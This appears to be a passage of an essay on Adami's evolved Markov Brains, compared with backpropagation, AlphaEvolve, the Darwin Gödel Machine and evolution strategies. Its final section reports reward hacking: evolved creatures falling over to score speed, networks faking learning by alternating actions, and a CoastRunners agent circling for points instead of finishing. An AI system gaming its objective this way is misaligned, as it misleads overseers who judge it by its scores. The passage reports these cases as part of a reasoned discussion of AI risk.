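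The researchers wrote out the complete logic of one perfect brain as eight rules. The rule for neuron 10 has five alternative conditions, the longest of which involves five neurons. They still describe designs like this as "epistemically opaque", meaning that people don't understand them at a fundamental level. This supports Adami's claim that evolution can build a working brain without anyone knowing how it works. It also means that evolving such a brain doesn't necessarily teach people how it works.

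Most populations fail at this task because they get stuck. They settle on a brain that earns about 80% of the maximum fitness, and any path to a better one leads through worse ones. Schossau, Adami and Hintze (2016), in *Information-theoretic Neuro-correlates Boost Evolution of Cognitive Systems*, tried to get around this by rewarding a second property along with performance. The fitness of a brain became

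$$\omega = 1.1^{\alpha}\left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{\kappa_{\max}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is its performance, $\kappa$ its score on the other property and $\kappa_{\max}$ the highest possible score. Suppose two brains catch blocks equally well, but one has no $R$ and the other has half the maximum. The second gets 1.5 times the fitness, the same advantage as about four extra points of performance. Normally, a mutation that improved a brain's memory without yet improving its catching would spread or disappear by luck. Under this rule selection favors it, and a later mutation may put the memory to use.

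Schossau and colleagues tried eight properties, with 128 populations for each. Five of them, including $R$, made populations improve faster and reach a higher average performance. The biggest gains came from rewarding long genomes, which have room for more gates, and from rewarding sparse wiring. Rewarding dense wiring did worse than rewarding performance alone. In a second task, in which brains had to produce an unpredictable sequence of 0s and 1s, dense wiring helped and sparse wiring hurt. (The paper's conclusions favor dense wiring in general, which doesn't fit its own block-catching results.)

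The success of $R$ here supports Adami's theory less than it first appears to, because the experimenters have to decide which features of the world matter before they can compute $R$. In the original study they chose four: whether any sensor detects the block, which side it is on, how big it is and which way it is moving. Rewarding a brain for representing these features therefore uses the experimenters' knowledge of how to solve the problem to guide evolution. Rewarding a long genome worked better, even though it uses no such knowledge.

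### Judging the length of a tone

Another experiment tested whether evolved brains resemble human ones in ways that nobody selected for. Devin McAuley, a psychologist at Michigan State, had played students a steady series of beeps with one at a higher pitch, and asked whether that beep was longer or shorter than the rest. In *What gets your attention?*, Adami describes how he, McAuley and Ali Tehrani-Saleh evolved Markov Brains to do the same task. They published the study in *Neural Computation* in 2024.

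Each brain had 14 neurons for computing, plus one that received the tone and one that gave the answer. The team evolved 50 populations and kept the best brain from each. The tones came at regular intervals of 10 to 25 time units, and a standard tone lasted about half the interval. Most of the brains did the task perfectly in fewer than 2,000 generations.

The task got harder for the brains as the intervals got longer, almost exactly as Weber's law predicts. The law, which comes from research on human perception, holds that the smallest difference a person can notice grows in proportion to the size of the stimulus. Someone who can barely tell a 100-millisecond tone from a 110-millisecond one will need a difference of about 100 milliseconds when the tone lasts a second.

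The team then played the brains beeps that came off the beat. Students tend to judge a late beep as long and an early one as short, even when it is exactly as long as the others. According to Adami, the brains are fooled in the same way. (One sentence in his post gives the opposite direction for the brains, but it conflicts with this statement and with his worked example.)

In that example, the beeps come every 10 units and a standard beep lasts 5. The brain hears a long beep of 6 units, but it starts 2 units early, so it ends 4 units after the beat. A short beep of 4 units that starts on the beat ends at the same moment. The brain finishes in the same state in both cases and answers "short".

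Adami thinks the evolved brain ignores when the beep starts. Every beep during evolution began on the beat, so only the end could reveal its length. He thinks human attention may work partly like this, going to the parts of a signal where people expect to learn something. McAuley's work with students had favored a different theory, in which attention peaks on the beat and an off-beat tone gets less of it.

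This is a good use of evolved brains because it produced an explanation that psychologists can test, but it doesn't show that the explanation is true of people. The brains had never heard an off-beat tone, whereas any student has heard many sounds that started at unexpected times, so people may make the same mistake for another reason. Researchers could check this by including some off-beat tones while the brains evolve. If Adami is right, the illusion should then shrink or disappear.

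### Evolution compared with backpropagation

In *Neuroevolution gives rise to more focused information transfer compared to backpropagation*, Hintze and Adami (2022) tested whether evolution produces a different kind of brain than ordinary training does, which the two experiments above don't show. They used recurrent neural networks, which can hold memories because their neurons feed back into one another, and trained 50 by each method. Each network had 16 recurrent neurons and had to identify a block as large or small, bright or dark, and on the left or the right. The block appeared for two of four time steps, sometimes early and sometimes late. All 100 networks learned to do the task perfectly, so they could differ only in how they did it.

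Evolution took over 2,000 generations of 100 networks, or at least 200,000 rounds of scoring, to produce each finished network. Backpropagation took 5,000 passes through the training examples. Each pass requires more computation than a round of scoring because it includes a backward sweep, but evolution still needed far more computation in total on this tiny problem.

To compare the finished networks, Hintze and Adami measured transfer entropy, the information that one neuron's current state provides about another neuron's next state, beyond what the second neuron's own current state already provides:

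$$TE_{i\to j} = I\!\left(X^{(j)}_{t+1};\,X^{(i)}_{t}\mid X^{(j)}_{t}\right).$$

Transfer entropy has the same form as $R$, with one neuron in place of the world. Measured between pairs of neurons, it can miss information that inputs carry only in combination. If a neuron computes exclusive-or from two random inputs, its output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 when only one input is known. The transfer entropy from each input is therefore zero, even though the two together determine the output. In earlier work, the two researchers had compared pairs of neurons and found no difference between the training methods. This time they measured the information flowing from groups of neurons to a single neuron.

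As groups of neurons got larger, the information they passed on increased more in the evolved networks than in the others. Information per neuron was highest for groups of three in the evolved networks and groups of two in the others. The evolved networks also lost less performance when the researchers added random noise to their connections.

Hintze and Adami attribute this robustness to redundancy, on the grounds that information spread over a larger group is harder to disrupt. A simpler explanation is that the evolutionary algorithm selects for robustness. It randomly changes the connections every time it copies a network, so a network that still performs well after small changes leaves more successful descendants. Standard backpropagation does not select for robustness in this way. A fairer test would add noise to the connections during backpropagation as well.

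Hintze and Adami end the paper by suggesting that sparse networks trained by evolution might have an advantage over a large class of existing designs. Results from one task with 24 input patterns are weak evidence for this. They acknowledge that they compared only one version of each method, and the paper is inconsistent about which version of backpropagation they used.

### The limits of scale

The brains in these experiments don't learn during a test, because their gates or connections stay fixed once evolution or training ends. They therefore lack learning, one of Adami's five elements of intelligence. Markov Brains can learn, though, if they include a feedback gate, which Hintze and colleagues describe. The gate chooses its outputs by chance and records its recent choices. A positive signal makes those choices more likely in the future, and a negative one makes them less likely. Nobody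 tells the brain which events are good, so it also has to evolve a way to judge that from its senses.

Each brain also does only one task, and the tone experiment shows how narrow its skill can be. Moving a beep by only two time units made a brain give a wrong answer. People make the same mistake, but they can be told about the trick or decide to listen for the start of the beep.

Hintze and colleagues mention a version of the software that can handle thousands of neurons, but the group's methods of analysis suit small brains. Sixteen two-state neurons have 65,536 possible combined states, few enough to count how often each one occurs. A nematode has 302 neurons, and if each were either on or off, there would be about $8 \times 10^{90}$ combined states. Researchers could still estimate $R$ for parts of such a brain, but they couldn't count how often each state of the whole brain occurs.

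The group's later work has used more computation on tasks of similar size. The experiments in *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (2021) ran 250 populations of 100 brains for 20,000 generations on block-catching, scoring half a billion brains, and ran twice as long on a memory task. Michigan State University lists two papers from the laboratory for 2025. One is about evolved circuits that retain memories in Wireworld, a simulated grid in which signals travel along wires, and the other is about evolving controllers for robot swarms.

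These experiments used very little computation by the standards of modern AI. The Markov Brains in the original block-catching experiment ran for about $3 \times 10^{11}$ time steps. Even if each step took 1,000 operations, which is a generous estimate, Grok 4's training run used more than a trillion times as much computation. The experiments therefore don't show what evolution could do with the resources that companies now devote to backpropagation. The small-scale results are not very encouraging, however. The block-catching task lasts 20 steps and has 80 starting positions, and after 10,000 generations 182 of the 200 populations had not solved it perfectly.

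## The argument tested against AI systems since 2021

Adami wants to evolve minds because nobody knows how minds work. That is a good reason not to write one by hand, but it doesn't favor evolution over backpropagation, because training doesn't require that knowledge either. To train a network, engineers choose its layout, its data and a measure of error. Backpropagation then adjusts the weights, which can number in the billions, and nobody decides what any one of them should be. Adami's group similarly chooses the number of neurons, the kinds of gate and the task when it evolves a Markov Brain. People can understand either process and still understand very little about the network it produces.

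### Ability without understanding

Training has given language models abilities that no engineer programmed, such as composing verse and adding numbers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does both.

The model often picks candidate rhyme words before it starts the second line of a rhyming couplet, then builds the line to reach one of them. It adds 36 and 59 by working along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer and the other works out that the last digit must be 5, and together they give 95. When someone asks the model how it got the answer, it describes carrying the one, the standard method taught in school.

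The researchers had to discover all this after training, much as Adami's group had to work out how its finished block-catching brain worked. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those covered only part of what the network was doing. Claude's abilities came well before any full explanation of them, and Adami expected the same of evolved brains.

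A defender of Adami could reply that language models learn from text written by people, so their training starts from the output of evolved brains, a help that natural evolution didn't have. This is true, and it makes evolution more impressive, but it gives engineers no reason to repeat the process when they can use the text that already exists. The models also do more than repeat that text, since schoolbooks teach addition by carrying the one rather than by the two-path method that Claude developed.

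Adami's better defense is that his goal is a sentient machine with a body, and the ability to write rhymes or do sums does not test for that. *What gets your attention?*, the 2024 post in which he wrote that nobody had yet succeeded in making AI, does not discuss language models. He wants evolved brains partly as scientific models, which must behave as people do in laboratory experiments to get what he calls a "brain-permit". On his website, he presents evolved neural systems as a way to study perception, memory and intelligent behavior, a more modest aim than building a sentient robot.

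However, this defense changes the argument. In 2015 Adami's complaint was that engineers had failed to match human performance outside a few specialized arenas, and by that standard trained networks have since done very well. If the standard is sentience, not knowing how to measure it is as much of a problem for evolution as for training, because nobody can write a fitness function for it. Adami expects consciousness to begin when robots have to model each other's brains. But if consciousness comes with that ability, he needs a reason to think it wouldn't also come to a network trained to have it. A body might make the difference, but engineers can train networks in robots too.

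### Evolving programs with language models

Current AI does use evolution, mostly as an addition to trained models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of the same name that evolves computer programs. The user describes a problem and supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each attempt. The system shows some of the best programs so far to Google's Gemini language models, which propose changes. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and a database keeps them as possible parents for later rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as the source of mutations and the evaluator as the fitness function.

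One of the test problems was the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The number is six in two dimensions, as anyone can check with coins, but it is unknown in eleven. An evaluator can still easily check a proposed arrangement and count the spheres. AlphaEvolve found an eleven-dimensional arrangement of 593 spheres, a new record.

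AlphaEvolve differs most from Adami's experiments in its mutations. A Markov Brain's genome mutates at random, and a random change to a program usually breaks it. A language model trained on a great deal of code can propose a change that has some chance of working. AlphaEvolve needed only 15 mutations to produce a program that found a way to multiply 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method from 1969 takes 49. This success of evolution depended on gradients both in training Gemini and in the evolved program, which was itself a gradient-based search.

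Google DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The system matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. It also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and it sped up a core calculation in Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The scheduling rule is ordinary code that engineers can read and debug, unlike the "epistemically opaque" brains of the block-catching experiment, so the opacity of an evolved solution depends on what is being evolved.

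The system is now used more widely. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists a 30% cut in one kind of DNA-sequencing error and a circuit that Google built into its next AI chips. AlphaEvolve also raised the share of cases in which a neural network finds a workable solution to a problem in running electricity grids, from 14% to over 88%. Google made the system generally available to cloud customers in July 2026, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). Using it still takes expertise. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who didn't have to know the answer but spent many months working out how to define the problem, discovering which constraints and rewards would steer AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions.

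*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied evolution to AI agents. Its senior authors include Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

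It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code around it: its tools, its instructions and its way of working. Then it repeats these steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent examines records of its own performance and proposes a new feature for itself.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
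4. The new agent takes a coding test. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The last step deals with the trouble that most Markov Brain populations had with catching blocks, where every path to a better brain led through worse ones. A mediocre agent survives in the archive and may have a useful descendant much later. A version that always built on the latest agent did worse. After 80 rounds, the full system had raised its score from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. It did this with only 80 agents, while each population in the block-catching experiment went through a million brains.

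The language model inside these agents never changed. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent could in principle rewrite its own training program, but they left that for later because training is expensive. They also kept the rules for choosing parents fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents edit the procedure that produces their successors. This matters outside programming because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing its own code, but an agent that gets better at some unrelated task may not.

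Adami's field deserves some credit for these systems. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces open-endedness, the attempt to reproduce evolution's endless supply of novelty, from artificial life to the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents. Hintze's laboratory now works with language models too. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), language models write self-replicating genomes and, in one experiment, serve as the parent. None of this work evolves a brain from nothing, though. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both depend on a language model, trained by backpropagation, to make their mutations useful.

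### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies come closer to what Adami had in mind, because they change a network's weights. Companies usually improve a trained language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and backpropagation makes the attempts that scored well more likely. An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of the model instead, scores each copy, and uses the scores to adjust the original. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the rule

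$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n,$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all the weights, $N$ the number of copies, $\varepsilon_n$ the random changes that produced copy $n$ (before scaling them down), and $\alpha$ a step size. $Z_n$ is the copy's score relative to the average, measured in standard deviations, so it is negative for a copy that did worse than average.

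The two-weight network that illustrated backpropagation shows how this works. Its weights were 0.5 and 2, its output was 1 instead of 2, and its error was 0.5. Here are four copies, with each weight moved up or down by 0.1:

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.26 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.14 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The copies with a higher $w_1$ did much better, and those with a higher $w_2$ did slightly better. With a step size of 0.1, the rule raises $w_1$ by about 0.097 and $w_2$ by about 0.023, and the error falls to 0.31. With backpropagation, $w_1$ mattered four times as much as $w_2$, and the evolution strategy gets almost the same ratio without a backward pass.

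Qiu and colleagues tested the method on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 2, 3 and 9. They used only 30 copies at a time on models with up to eight billion weights. Evolution strategies raised the share of puzzles one model with about three billion weights solved from 10% to 60.5%, while the best reinforcement learning run reached 32.5%. They also did better than reinforcement learning on the other six models tested. Nobody knows for certain why 30 copies are enough for models this large when the two-weight example used four. Qiu and colleagues suggest that only a few independent directions may matter in a model that has already been trained.

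These results don't show that evolution can replace backpropagation, because every model in the experiment had already learned language through backpropagation, and evolution only tuned it. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made the method about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models with many copies. They also used it instead of backpropagation to train language models from the start. These models are an unusual kind of network that calculates entirely in whole numbers, which rules out the small, smooth changes that backpropagation needs.

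It is debatable whether this is evolution in Darwin's sense. In Adami's experiments the best brains leave copies of themselves, whereas an evolution strategy discards every copy and moves the parent toward a weighted average of the changes. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) describes three cases, two with language models and one with a small image network, in which the copies did worse than the parent for nearly all of the run while the parent kept improving. The four copies above show a little of this, with an average error of 0.52 compared with the parent's 0.50. Most random changes to a good network damage it, but some do less damage than others, and the differences show which way to move the parent. On this reading, the method estimates the gradient that backpropagation computes, and its success has little to do with natural selection.

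Evolution strategies still have practical uses. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to make a model's answer to a question agree with its separate answer about whether it knows. Ordinary backpropagation can't compute a gradient across the two answers. But the method needs a lot of computation, according to *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026). It may also damage what a model already knows, judging by the title of *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026).

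### Are evolved robots harmless?

In the abstract of *Evolving robot brains*, his 2015 talk to the American Physical Society, Adami wrote that evolved robots "do not present a threat to humans", because their brains develop at the same speed as people's and they begin life as naive as infants. He said such a robot would be born with instincts and a capacity to learn, and would need "a decade or two" of exploration and training to reach human-level intelligence. Presumably people would notice a dangerous robot in that time and correct it, as parents do with children.

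The comparison with children fails because a robot's brain is software. Once one robot has spent twenty years growing up, its owner can copy the finished brain into a thousand others, so none of them needs a childhood. Adami's group already downloads evolved brains into robots. Learning needn't take twenty years either. Adami says that a computer can speed up evolution, and it can also speed up a simulated childhood. At a hundred times real time, twenty years of experience takes 73 days. He could answer that a simulation leaves out much of the real world, so robots would still have to learn the rest slowly. But a thousand robots could pool what they learned, which children can't do.

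We also can't tell much about how a robot will turn out from the fact that it starts out naive. Much depends on its instincts, which come from the fitness function, and evolved programs often satisfy a fitness function in ways nobody intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Adami co-wrote, is the best-known collection of such cases. In one case, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving over land, so he scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that picked up speed by falling over. Sims fixed this by giving the creatures time to settle before scoring began.

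Another case is directly relevant to robots that are supposed to be born ready to learn. Researchers wanted to evolve networks that could learn to tell food from poison, so they changed which objects were poisonous every generation. Some networks scored very well even though they had almost no internal neurons and ignored most of their sensory input. The researchers had always presented food and poison in turn, and these networks just alternated between eating and not eating. Randomizing the order solved the problem. Both cases were harmless and easy to fix once someone noticed, but anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought that the creatures could walk and the networks could learn.

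Training has the same weakness. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describes a program that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, by reinforcement learning. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a program seeking points would also finish the race. Instead of finishing, the program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

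There is some evidence that evolution strategies are less prone to this. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for short answers, reinforcement learning sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a penalty for straying too far from the original model. The evolution strategy never did, even without the penalty. They suggest that an evolution strategy favors a trick only if it works in many slightly altered copies of the model. That would protect against fragile tricks, but not against one like falling over, which still works when the tower is slightly altered.

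Harvey (2024), in *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife*, gives a different reason not to fear a robot takeover. He argues that AI researchers have built tools, which have no motivations of their own, so any danger comes from the people who use them. The boat race doesn't refute this, because a program can pursue points without having motives. But it suggests that a lack of motives is less reassuring than Harvey thinks, since a tool that reliably pursues the wrong target can still do damage.

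Harvey's argument doesn't help Adami, who wants to build something other than a tool. A robot evolved to beat competitors and get resources, as Adami's definition of intelligence requires, could well behave as if it had motives. By 2023 Adami was less categorical. He opened that year's column by asking what dangers come with trying to build a sentient machine, and whether it is even ethical to try.
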